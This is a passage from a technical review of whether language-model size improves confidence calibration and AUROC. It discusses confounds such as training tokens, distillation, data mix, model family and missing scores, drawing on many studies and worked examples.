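Even a score that fully corrected for accuracy would leave open what had improved it. The larger models in a size ladder have often read more text as well, and extra text might improve confidence without any change in size. Suppose AUROC depends on both in a simple way:

AUROC = k + b × log10(parameters) + c × log10(tokens)

Here b is the gain from ten times as many parameters, c is the gain from ten times as many training tokens, and k is a constant. If a developer gives every model 20 tokens per parameter, log10(tokens) always equals log10(parameters) + 1.3, and the formula becomes

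AUROC = (k + 1.3c) + (b + c) × log10(parameters)

The slope of the plot is b + c, and nothing in the data shows how it divides:

| Parameters | Tokens | AUROC if b = 0.04, c = 0 | AUROC if b = 0, c = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 20B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10B | 200B | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 100B | 2,000B | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 10B | 20B | 0.74 | 0.70 |

No statistical method can distinguish between the two explanations using only the top three models, because their parameter counts and training token counts vary together. The 10B model settles the question because it was trained on only 20B tokens and so doesn't follow that pattern.

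*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits success rates on maths problems with a more realistic formula, which has separate terms for parameters and tokens, each shrinking as its quantity grows. If tokens rise in step with parameters, this formula still can't separate their effects, because either term could be the one for parameters and the fit would be equally good.

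Both b and b + c are reasonable measures of the effect of size. A developer who always adds training text along with parameters needs b + c, while anyone claiming that parameters themselves improve self-knowledge needs b.

### Token counts and distillation within families

Restricting a study to one family doesn't guarantee that the models were trained on the same number of tokens. According to Google's Gemma 3 technical report, the 1B model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the 4B on 4 trillion, the 12B on 12 trillion and the 27B on 14 trillion. Across these four models, the logarithms of parameters and tokens have a correlation of 0.98. A regression could in principle estimate b and c separately, but the standard error of b would be about five times as large as if tokens were unrelated to size. A plot against size alone would have a slope of roughly b + 0.64c.

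This affects results described earlier. When Shen's Gemma ladder goes from 1B to 12B, parameters rise twelvefold and training tokens sixfold.

The Gemma 3 models also learned by distillation during pretraining. Each one learned to match a teacher model's probabilities for possible next tokens. These probabilities carry more information than the single token that came next in the training text.

The Llama models were trained less uniformly. Meta made the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models by pruning the 8B Llama 3.1 model, then trained them on up to 9 trillion tokens, using the outputs of the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models as targets. The 8B model was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens without another model's outputs as targets. Comparisons of the 1B, 3B and 8B models therefore mix differences in training method and token count with differences in size.

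Qwen3's technical report gives 36 trillion pretraining tokens for the family, so differences in later training are the main problem when comparing its sizes. After pretraining, Alibaba put the 32B model through a four-stage process that includes reinforcement learning, but trained the dense models from 0.6B to 14B mostly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models. The 14B and 32B models therefore differ in training method as well as size.

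Distillation could affect a model's confidence considerably, because a teacher's probabilities reflect how uncertain the teacher is. A small model trained on those probabilities may estimate uncertainty better than its size would otherwise allow, which would flatten any trend with size. This is a guess for language models, but distillation reversed the correlation between parameter count and AUROC among the XCiT image classifiers described earlier.

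### What each design holds fixed

| Design | Holds fixed | Leaves unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Several sizes, equal tokens | Amount of text, and usually data mix | Tokens per parameter, accuracy |
| One size, several checkpoints | Parameter count and architecture | Learning rate, accuracy, sometimes data mix |
| Grid of sizes and checkpoints | Size or tokens, one at a time | Learning rate, accuracy |

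Models of different sizes trained on the same number of tokens can differ in how thoroughly they are trained. Every model in EleutherAI's Pythia family was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter for the 70M model and 25 for the 12B model. The small model has probably learned nearly all it can, while the large one would still improve with more text. The design estimates b at 300 billion tokens, and the estimate could be different at 10 trillion.

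Comparing a checkpoint from the middle of a training run with the finished model mixes the effect of more tokens with the effect of lowering the learning rate. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, and models improve noticeably as it falls, so the finished model has had an improvement that the checkpoint hasn't.

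Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, considered the public checkpoints unsuitable for this reason and trained their own small models. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. At each token budget, they copied the model, lowered the copy's learning rate to complete its training, and measured the copy while the original continued training. Their largest model had only 170 million parameters, and doing the same for a 32B model would be expensive.

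A grid of model sizes and training stages varies both parameter count and training tokens. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used three Pythia sizes at three stages of training to study how much ability models lose when compressed. It didn't measure uncertainty, but someone could score confidence on the same nine models without training any new ones.

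Published accuracies for Olmo 3, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), show what a grid adds. These are for TriviaQA, after 10% of pretraining and at the end:

| Model | At 0.55–0.59 trillion tokens | At 5.5–5.9 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.9% | 65.6% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 62.7% | 77.7% |

Training on ten times as much text adds 13.7 points at 7B and 15.0 points at 32B. Increasing the size from 7B to 32B adds 10.8 points when the models are 10% of the way through training and 12.1 points at the end. The two effects are close to additive, so the simple formula fits fairly well here. If Ai2 had released only the 10% checkpoint of the 7B model and the finished 32B model, a reader would have attributed the whole 25.8-point difference to size.

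### Pythia

Much of the controlled evidence is token-level, meaning it concerns the probabilities a model gives to the next token of a text. The "correct" token is the one that comes next in the text. An answer-level study scores confidence in a whole answer, which a user needs to decide whether to trust that answer.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, ran an early controlled study. They tested eight Pythia sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order, and a series of checkpoints of the 1.4B model. They calculated ECE on three tasks:

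- On the next token of ordinary text, every size had an ECE below 0.1, with little difference between the smallest and the largest. Over training, accuracy kept rising long after ECE had levelled off.
- On the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, accuracy and calibration both improved clearly with size and with training.
- On the multiple-choice test MMLU, accuracy was barely above chance at every size, yet ECE fell steadily as models grew. It also fell over most of the 1.4B model's training, then rose at the last checkpoint.

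Only MMLU comes close to measuring answer-level calibration, since the token there is the letter of the chosen option. Accuracy also happened to be nearly equal across model sizes, so rising accuracy can't explain the fall in ECE. Confidence moved into a lower and narrower range in the larger models, which shows that larger Pythia models were less overconfident when guessing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more aware of what they can't do, but the result doesn't show that they knew which guesses were wrong. With four options and an accuracy near 25%, a model can reach an ECE of about zero by giving every answer 25% confidence, and the study doesn't report AUROC.

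*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) looked for self-knowledge more directly by training linear probes on Pythia models to detect whether a model knows a fact. The probes' advantage over a random baseline grew with each increase in size across the 70M, 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B models. In the 1.4B model, their accuracy on new examples started at the baseline and rose gradually over the model's training. On this measure, both b and c appear to be positive. However, a larger model also gives the probe more inputs (5,120 numbers per layer in the 12B model, against 512 in the 70M model), so some of the size trend may come from the probe.

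### Entropy calibration in four families

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy with its log loss on human text. Entropy is the model's average uncertainty about each next token while it writes its own text, and log loss is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens people wrote. The two are equal if the model's uncertainty is right on average. In practice, entropy rises as a generated text gets longer, because each odd token makes the next one harder to predict.

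They measured the gap in models from 0.5B to 70B on Wikipedia passages, short stories and programming solutions, then fitted gap ∝ parameters^x for each family:

| Families | Exponent x, Wikipedia and stories | Exponent x, code |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and Llama 2 | about 0.0 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

An exponent of −0.13 means a tenfold increase in size shrinks the gap by 26%, and an exponent of −0.35 means it shrinks the gap by 55%. So on ordinary text, the gap shrank slowly with size in the newer families and hardly at all in the older ones.

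Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because of their data, particularly a late phase of training on higher-quality, less varied text. They warn that, among the families they study, only Pythia's training details are public, and that separating model size, dataset size and data mix would require controlled experiments. The Llama 3 series illustrates the difficulty because it includes the distilled 1B and 3B models.

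Their theory has an identification problem of its own. It models a language model as derailing when it generates a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the r-th most common token falls as 1/r^α, the chance of that happening is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

where m is the number of training tokens. With α = 1.5, as they measured for code, the exponent is −0.33. With α near 1, as in ordinary text, it is near 0. The measured slopes are close to these values, but they are slopes in parameters, and the theory is about tokens. Cao and colleagues bridge the gap by supposing that the two grow in proportion.

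That supposition fails for Pythia and Llama 2, where models of every size were trained on the same amount of text. If only tokens mattered, the slope should be zero everywhere for both families. It is zero on ordinary text but not on code, so parameters seem to have some effect that the theory leaves out. The paper's estimate that cutting the error tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data also depends on treating a slope in parameters as a slope in tokens.

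All these results are for base models, which have not been trained as assistants. Instruction tuning lowered entropy, and in the largest models entropy fell below log loss, which reversed the direction of the error. A size trend in base models may therefore be a poor guide to the chat models built from them.

### Disagreement between separately trained models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also studied next-token predictions, but they used ensembles of same-size models that differ mostly in their random seed. The seed sets a model's starting values and often the order of its training text. When the models in an ensemble disagree about the next token, at least some of them must be wrong. The researchers measured disagreement by how much pooling the models' predictions lowers log loss.

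Disagreement fell as the number of parameters, N, increased in every family. In the public families, it scaled as N^−0.118 to N^−0.200, so a tenfold increase in size reduced it by 24% to 37%.

The rates are hard to compare because the families differ in how training tokens vary with model size. Pythia used the same number of tokens at every size, and its rate was N^−0.138. Delphi had the steepest rate, N^−0.200, but its models range from 447M to 9.7B parameters and its token budgets from 1.2 billion to 160 billion. Its slope may be steeper because its larger models were also trained on far more text, or because its data are different. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues state that their size laws describe each family's actual combination of parameters and training tokens.

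Their own small character-level models do separate parameter count from the amount of training text. Beyond about 25 bytes of text per parameter, further training changed disagreement very little, but disagreement still fell with model size, as N^−0.082. For disagreement, c is therefore close to zero and b is small but nonzero, at least below 170 million parameters.

Larger models could disagree less because they make the same mistakes, so less disagreement doesn't necessarily mean better uncertainty estimates. The share of a model's avoidable log loss that pooling removes is a more useful measure. In Pythia models trained on the same number of tokens, that share rises from 8.1% at 14M parameters to 11.7% at 410M. The exact values depend on an estimate of how much loss no model could avoid.

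The study also reports very low ordinary ECE for the most likely next token. For Qwen2.5 base models, it falls from about 1.3 percentage points at 0.5B to 0.6 at 72B, with no clear change after 14B. The smallest Qwen2.5 model in Shen's experiment had an ECE of 49.7 points when asked how confident it was in its answers to science questions. Good next-token calibration evidently doesn't carry over to stated confidence, and a size trend in one is weak evidence for a trend in the other.

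### Data mix

DataDecide, also from Ai2, is a set of models made for comparing training data. Ai2 trained the same architecture on 25 different corpora, at a range of sizes up to about 1B parameters, with three seeds each. The models got about 100 tokens per parameter, so size and tokens rise together and the suite can't separate b from c. Researchers can still use it to compare data mixes while holding size and tokens fixed.

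Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested DataDecide models trained on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, and on Dolma, which adds books, code and other sources. The table gives two token-level results on web text from August 2026. "Correctable loss" is how much log loss falls when a small network adjusts a model's probabilities without seeing the text. Any such reduction means the original probabilities were miscalibrated.

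| Parameters | Disagreement, C4 | Disagreement, Dolma | Correctable loss, C4 | Correctable loss, Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 191M | 0.0273 | 0.0268 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 372M | 0.0247 | 0.0235 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 598M | 0.0243 | 0.0230 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 1,280M | 0.0208 | 0.0198 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

(Disagreement is in nats per byte and correctable loss in thousandths of a bit per byte.)

Model size and training tokens together affect disagreement more than the data mix does. Disagreement falls by about a quarter from the smallest model to the largest, while switching from C4 to Dolma lowers it by 2% to 5%. At the three larger sizes, that switch lowers disagreement about as much as making the model 40% bigger.

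Correctable loss, by contrast, hardly changes over a nearly sevenfold increase in size, but it is 1.7 to 2 times as high in the C4 models as in the Dolma models. If a study compared a small model trained on C4 with a large one trained on Dolma, miscalibration would roughly halve, and a plot against size would make this look like an effect of parameter count when it came from the training data.

The amounts are less than a tenth of a percent of total log loss and come from one seed per size. There was no consistent difference between the two corpora under a simpler correction that adjusted only the most likely token's probability, which is the part closest to a confidence score. So data mix can affect token-level calibration, but this experiment doesn't show that it affects confidence in answers.

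Data mix affects accuracy, and therefore every score that depends on accuracy. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) had 1B DataDecide models rate the severity of distress in posts about well-being. It compared a model trained on all of Dolma with versions trained without some of Dolma's sources. Removing code lowered macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights each severity level equally, by 0.171. Removing both code and maths lowered it by 0.191, and removing Reddit posts lowered it by 0.129. The paper describes these shifts as affecting calibration, but it applies that word to how the models used the severity scale, and it didn't score their confidence.

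### Olmo 3 and Marin checkpoints

*Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) provides answer-level evidence from pretraining checkpoints of three open models: Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B. The researchers tested the checkpoints on about 5,000 questions each from TriviaQA and the quiz show Jeopardy, and GPT-5.4 graded the answers. In an audit of 100 questions, one of the researchers agreed with GPT-5.4's grades whenever the reference answer was complete.

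One source of confidence was self-consistency, measured by grouping ten likely answers by meaning and taking the total probability of the top group. The other was an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to make the model rate its answers from 0 to 9. Some adapters were trained on the checkpoints being tested, and others only on earlier checkpoints.

The two Olmo models read nearly the same amount of text, so comparing them estimates the effect of size at equal tokens. These AUROCs pool four checkpoints, from 40% to 100% of training:

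| Source of confidence | TriviaQA, 7B | TriviaQA, 32B | Jeopardy, 7B | Jeopardy, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.884 | 0.903 | 0.873 | 0.893 |
| Adapter, same checkpoints | 0.890 | 0.898 | 0.888 | 0.894 |
| Adapter, earlier checkpoints | 0.880 | 0.860 | 0.871 | 0.860 |

Self-consistency improves by about 0.02, which is unlikely to be chance with this many questions. An adapter trained on the same checkpoints improves by less than 0.01, and one trained on earlier checkpoints gets worse. So even with equal training tokens, the sign of b depends on where the confidence comes from. These gains are not corrected for accuracy, and the 32B model is about 11 points more accurate on TriviaQA.

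Wang and colleagues report results for different amounts of pretraining at a fixed size, using adapters that were each trained and tested on a single checkpoint of the 7B model. AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.860 after 10% of pretraining and 0.885 at the end, which makes c about 0.025 for a tenfold increase in text. The difference is roughly three standard errors, but each adapter was trained only once, and accuracy rose by 13.7 points over the same period.

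A high AUROC on these tests doesn't necessarily mean that a model is monitoring its own knowledge. When Wang and colleagues used the 7B model's self-consistency scores at 30% of training to predict whether later checkpoints' answers were correct, AUROC was still 0.832. Questions that are easy for one checkpoint tend to be easy for the next, so question difficulty accounts for most of the scores' predictive power.

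They therefore also looked only at questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. Difficulty can't help there, because the question is the same. If the two confidences are p1 and p2, the chance that the first answer is the right one, given that exactly one is, becomes

p1(1 − p2) / [p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1)]

Selecting such questions forces accuracy to 50%, so without this adjustment even calibrated confidence would look wrong. The adjustment treats the two answers as independent, and a version fitted to the data gave similar results.

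With learned and forgotten questions weighted equally, self-consistency on TriviaQA was higher for the right answer about 65% of the time in the 7B model and 68% in the 32B model. On Jeopardy, the figures were 67% and 66%. When question difficulty is controlled for, the larger model has a small advantage on TriviaQA and none on Jeopardy.

Marin shows why a series of checkpoints may not isolate tokens:

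| Marin 8B checkpoint | Tokens (trillions) | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jellyfish | 4.78 | 67.0% | 50.5% |
| Phoenix | 11.1 | 68.4% | 42.5% |
| Starling | 12.4 | 76.1% | 54.1% |

Marin's score rose 1.4 points on TriviaQA and fell 8 points on BioASQ over more than 6 trillion extra tokens of training. Over the next 1.3 trillion tokens, it rose 7.7 points on TriviaQA and 11.6 on BioASQ. A steady effect of token count can't produce that pattern. Marin's developers changed both the data mix and the learning rate between these phases, so a plot of uncertainty against tokens for this model would also reflect those changes.

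### Matching a large model's checkpoint to a small model's accuracy

Checkpoints also allow a comparison at equal accuracy that doesn't reweight or discard answers according to whether they were right. The researcher stops the large model early, at the point where it is exactly as accurate as the finished small one. Wang and colleagues didn't make this comparison, but their accuracies show where the match would fall for Olmo 3:

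| Test | 7B, finished | 32B at 10% | 32B at 20% | 32B at 30% | Estimated match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65.6% | 62.7% | 67.3% | 68.5% | 0.85 trillion tokens |
| Jeopardy | 78.6% | 75.4% | 80.0% | 81.8% | 0.89 trillion tokens |
| BioASQ | 51.1% | 46.9% | 50.3% | 52.2% | 1.3 trillion tokens |

The estimates assume that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of training tokens between checkpoints. Each test needs its own matched checkpoint because the 32B model catches up later in training on biomedical questions than on trivia.

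On TriviaQA, moving from the finished 7B model to the matched 32B checkpoint raises log10(parameters) by 0.66 and lowers log10(tokens) by 0.84. By the formula at the start of this section, AUROC changes by

0.66b − 0.84c

The two explanations that were indistinguishable on the collinear ladder now imply AUROC differences of opposite sign. With b = 0.04 and c = 0, the 32B checkpoint's AUROC is 0.026 higher. With b = 0 and c = 0.04, it is 0.034 lower. If parameters and tokens affect AUROC only by making the model more accurate, the two terms cancel and there is no difference. A clearly higher AUROC for the 32B checkpoint would therefore be good evidence that size improves confidence estimates in a way that accuracy doesn't explain.

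The published figures allow a rough forecast for adapters trained separately on each checkpoint. Their AUROC on TriviaQA averages 0.880 for the 7B model and 0.884 for the 32B model at equal tokens, and c was about 0.025. The forecast is 0.004 − 0.021 = −0.017, a slight disadvantage for the larger model. It assumes the 7B model's token effect also applies to the 32B model, so a real test could easily give a different result. For self-consistency, c can't be estimated because there is no single-checkpoint figure.

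Some differences remain after matching. The 32B checkpoint still has a high learning rate and the 7B model doesn't. A careful study would therefore finish training a copy of the checkpoint on a short schedule, then match accuracy again. As with difficulty bands, the researcher should choose the checkpoint using one half of the questions and score it on the other.

Two models with the same accuracy can also get different questions wrong. Over the last tenth of the 7B model's pretraining, its accuracy on TriviaQA rose by only 0.8 points, but 538 of its 4,960 answers switched between right and wrong (289 became right and 249 became wrong). Two models of different sizes could easily differ on more questions, and AUROC depends on which errors each model makes. Reporting how many questions only one of the two models answers correctly, and how confident each model was on those questions, would show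 whether the larger model fails on different questions or only assigns different confidence to the same failures.

The method works only on models whose developers release checkpoints, and so far it has been used mostly on base models. Wang and colleagues found that pretrained checkpoints were poor at stating their confidence without extra training. To test whether size improves a chat model's stated confidence, researchers would have to give the matched checkpoint and the small model the same instruction tuning, then check that their accuracies still matched.

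## Comparing sizes across model families

Few families come in enough sizes for a long ladder, so many studies put models from several developers into one plot. In this invented example, the plot gives the wrong answer:

| Family | Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1B | 0.70 |
| A | 8B | 0.68 |
| B | 30B | 0.80 |
| B | 70B | 0.78 |

A straight line fitted to the four points shows AUROC rising by 0.056 for each tenfold increase in parameters, yet within each family the larger model has the lower AUROC. The line rises only because family B has higher AUROCs throughout and contains the larger models. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

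### Slopes within families

The repair is to give each family its own level:

AUROC = k(family) + b × log10(parameters)

The constant k accounts for whatever a family's models have in common, so b depends only on differences between models of the same family. In the example, b is −0.027.

This version still assumes that size has the same effect in every family, which can be badly wrong. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exam questions in 91 languages. Between 8B and 70B, accuracy rose from 34.7% to 54.5% for Llama 3.1, but only from 38.0% to 38.5% for Apertus, a Swiss family. The paper's regression of accuracy on parameter count gives each family its own slope as well as its own level, and the same regression works for AUROC.

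Romanou and colleagues also explain that ignoring the grouping makes confidence intervals too narrow. Six sizes from one family aren't six independent pieces of evidence, because a quirk of the training data would show up in all six. A simple way to respect this is to calculate one slope per family and treat the slopes as the data. If n slopes have mean m and standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval for the average slope is

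m ± t × s / √n

where t is 4.30 for three families, 3.18 for four and 2.26 for ten. The interval therefore extends 1.6 standard deviations either side of the mean with four families, and 0.7 with ten. Four families can't establish much by direction alone, either. If size had no effect, all four slopes would still point the same way one time in eight. It takes six out of six to bring that chance below 5%.

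Even families from different developers may be related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) found that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was not trained independently of Meta's Llama 2 70B.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies how stable confidence is when the wording changes, uses a cruder correction. It converts each score to a number of standard deviations from its family's mean, then plots the results against model size. Scores tend to improve slightly with size, though often inconsistently between methods and models. Standardising removes differences in level between families, but it also discards how large each improvement is. In a family with two models, the better one gets the same standardised score whether it leads by 0.01 or 0.20.

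### Eighty models on one test

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, with known sizes from 0.6B to 671B parameters. They used a single prompt to request a short explanation, an answer letter, a confidence from 0 to 100 and, where the model was unsure, hedging words such as "probably". They took three confidence scores from each response: the stated number, the average token probability, and a score that another model, Llama 4 Maverick, assigned to the hedging.

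Their main plot pools every family, and from it they conclude that larger models tend to have lower ECE and higher AUROC. To isolate size, they turn to the dense Qwen3 models, which use all their parameters for every token. They write that the 14B and 32B models consistently outperform the smaller ones on both scores, with gains that level off at larger sizes. Their tables are less tidy. These are the AUROCs, including a further score based on agreement among sampled answers:

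| Qwen3 | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Hedging | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| 1.7B | 39.9% | 0.584 | 0.778 | 0.698 |
| 4B | 52.9% | 0.691 | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| 8B | 58.7% | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.734 |
| 14B | 63.2% | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| 32B | 69.7% | 0.689 | 0.705 | 0.817 |

Stated confidence works best at 8B, and at 32B it does no better than at 4B. With about 12,000 questions, the drop from 8B to 32B is around three standard errors, so it probably isn't chance. Hedging gets worse as the models get larger, while agreement gets better. A study of these six models could therefore report any of the three trends, depending on which measure it used.

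The full results include three other families with at least three sizes. The slopes below come from fitting a line to each family's published AUROCs, and give the change for a tenfold increase in parameters:

| Family | Sizes | Stated, smallest and largest | Slope | Hedging, smallest and largest | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B–27B | 0.513, 0.718 | +0.14 | 0.754, 0.747 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B–405B | 0.599, 0.712 | +0.07 | 0.755, 0.729 | −0.02 |
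| Qwen2.5 | 3B–32B | 0.596, 0.709 | +0.11 | 0.767, 0.737 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B–32B | 0.526, 0.689 | +0.11 | 0.763, 0.705 | −0.04 |

For stated confidence, the pooled trend isn't a case of Simpson's paradox. The average slope across the four families is 0.11, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.16. Two of the families come from Alibaba, and averaging them into one leaves three independent units and widens the interval to 0.01 to 0.20. For hedging, the average slope is −0.02 and the interval just includes zero.

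None of these AUROCs is adjusted for accuracy. Gemma 3 1B got 17.5% of the questions right, and most had ten options, so it was probably guessing much of the time, as on Shen's science questions. Much of the rise in stated confidence may come from models guessing less as they get larger.

### Family, generation and scale

Seifi and colleagues chose their twelve multimodal models in a way that makes the comparison much cleaner. They took two series, InternVL and QwenVL, two generations of each, and three sizes of each generation. Their AUROCs can therefore show what changes with size, with generation and with developer:

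| Average change in AUROC | Least certain token | P(True) | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest to largest size | +0.01 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Older to newer generation, similar size | −0.03 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| InternVL to QwenVL | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

P(True) improves with size in all four generations (+0.13, +0.03, +0.12 and +0.09). Treating the generations as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.16 for the mean gain. The changes for agreement are −0.01, +0.02, +0.06 and −0.05, which are compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. The largest model in each generation ranges from 26B to 72B, so the four comparisons don't cover quite the same range of sizes.

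Newer generations were more accurate, but two of the three scores were slightly worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. A study that compared a small old model with a large new one could therefore miss a real gain from size. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that calibration improved with size in most of the families it tested, but that the newer Gemma 3 models were less accurate and worse calibrated than the original Gemma models.

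### Why families differ at the same size

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, can change the AUROC of a confidence score as much as a large increase in size. In Tao and colleagues' results, the AUROC of stated confidence for Qwen3 8B is 0.660 for the base model, 0.712 after post-training and 0.764 when the model reasons at length before answering. The total gain of 0.10 about equals the average gain from a tenfold increase in size. Some of the gain probably comes from accuracy, which rises from 55.6% to 84.0%.

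In Tao and colleagues' tables, post-training raises the ECE of token probabilities at all six sizes with both versions, although they write that it lowers ECE and raises AUROC for all three kinds of confidence. At 4B, for example, ECE rises from 0.324 to 0.418 while accuracy stays at 53%. If a study mixes base and post-trained models, its scores can therefore rise or fall across sizes for reasons unrelated to size.

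Families also differ in how much confidence their models express. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. Models that said yes more often than others on one benchmark tended to do so on the rest, and Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. This tendency directly affects ECE. It affects AUROC only if it changes how answers rank by confidence or creates more ties, for example when a model gives nearly every answer 95% confidence.

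*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) used regressions to predict how closely the confidence that models express in words agrees with their token probabilities. The shape of a model's confidence distributions predicted that agreement better than its family, version or size did. Family may still matter, because a family's training may be what gives its models those distributions.

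Underconfidence can even reverse a trend within one family. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025), a 7B model had an ECE 88% lower than that of a 70B model from the same family on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but its Brier score was 29% worse. All the models were underconfident on this test. As the formulas for ECE showed, higher accuracy makes an underconfident model's ECE worse if its confidence doesn't rise too, so the 70B model's ECE may have been worse partly because it was more accurate.

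### Answers without a readable confidence

Small models are more likely to ignore the required format, and researchers must then decide how to handle the missing scores. In Shen's study, Llama 3.2 1B followed the format exactly in only 27.7% of its responses. A more lenient program recovered a usable confidence for 71.6% of the questions, compared with more than 99% for each of the other ten models. Among the multimodal models of Seifi and colleagues, the share of unreadable stated confidences ranged from 2.7% to 25.9% and didn't reliably fall as models got larger.

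Suppose a small model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right, and 280 of its responses have no readable confidence. Of these, 240 are wrong and 40 are right. The other 720 responses are half right and half wrong. If the researcher drops the unreadable responses, the model's AUROC is 0.60. Treating them as zero confidence raises it to 0.70, because most of them are wrong.

Tao and colleagues think something like this explains why hedging worked so well for small models. Those models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, and the judge tended to give such responses low confidence. Many of those responses were wrong, so AUROC was high even though the models hadn't expressed any doubt.

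The study also dropped responses when a program couldn't extract an answer or a confidence. This removed 17% of responses on average, and up to 5,000 of the 12,032 for Qwen3 0.6B. To check whether this affected the results, Tao and colleagues recalculated GPT-4.1 mini's scores on random samples balanced by subject, and found them stable once a sample included at least half of the questions. But a small model's failures aren't random, and may well fall on the questions that are hardest for it. Dropping those would also inflate its accuracy. A study of model size should report the share of missing scores for every model and calculate AUROC both ways.

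### Which parameter count?

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the two models compare as follows:

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20.9B | 3.6B |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 116.8B | 5.1B |

The larger model has 5.6 times as many total parameters but only 1.4 times as many active ones. If its AUROC were 0.03 higher, the slope would be 0.04 per tenfold increase in total parameters, but 0.20 per tenfold increase in active ones. The choice between total and active parameters matters even more in a series that mixes model families. The series in *SELFDOUBT* runs from Qwen3-4B to GPT-OSS 120B, which has 29 times as many total parameters as Qwen3-4B but only 1.3 times as many active ones.

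Qwen3 allows a more direct comparison, because its 30B mixture-of-experts model has about as many parameters as its dense 32B model but activates only 3B per token. Tao and colleagues found that the 30B model had a higher AUROC with stated confidence (0.733 against 0.689) but a lower one with agreement among samples (0.789 against 0.817). The 30B model's accuracy was 3.5 points lower. They suggest that mixture-of-experts models may estimate uncertainty better, but caution that few pairs are comparable. Plotting results against active rather than total parameters would put the 30B model next to the dense 4B model and make small models look much better.

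The developers of most closed models publish neither count. Researchers can sometimes rank the models within a family by name, but they can't calculate a slope against size. In the 80-model study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, mini and full models had AUROCs of 0.712, 0.765 and 0.748 for stated confidence. If the names follow the sizes, the middle model, mini, did best. Guessing the sizes of such models adds an error that regression can't remove.

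### Good scores without self-knowledge

A slope that remains after all these checks shows that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better in larger models. It doesn't show that larger models have better self-knowledge, because some questions are hard for almost every model, and confidence could improve by tracking that shared difficulty.

Suppose a test has 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. A small model gets 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right. It gives every easy question high confidence and every hard question low confidence, so its AUROC is 0.81. Another model, or a teacher who had never used a language model, could have supplied the same labels. If a larger model uses these labels and gets 99% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right, its AUROC is 0.85. AUROC has risen with size, even though neither model's confidence contains any information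 specific to that model. Within either half of the test, every question has the same confidence, so AUROC is 0.5 for both models.

Moran and Whiting tested whether models' judgments of what they can answer reflect anything beyond this shared difficulty. On most benchmarks, they removed helpful context, such as the passage containing the answer, and asked each model whether it could answer without it. On the factual benchmarks, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

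They then compared the models in pairs to test whether a model that said it could answer a question did better than one that said it couldn't. They measured this with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when the two always agree. The average was only 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad maths. Among pairs with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except a set of competition maths problems, where the average was 0.072. This remaining relationship came from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model. The reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could.

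They also asked one model per benchmark, or two for general knowledge, the same question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. The comparison is the average of a single yes or no from every model:

| Benchmark | Model | AUROC, own judgment | AUROC, all models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
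| Competition maths | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Olympiad maths | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Scientific code | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
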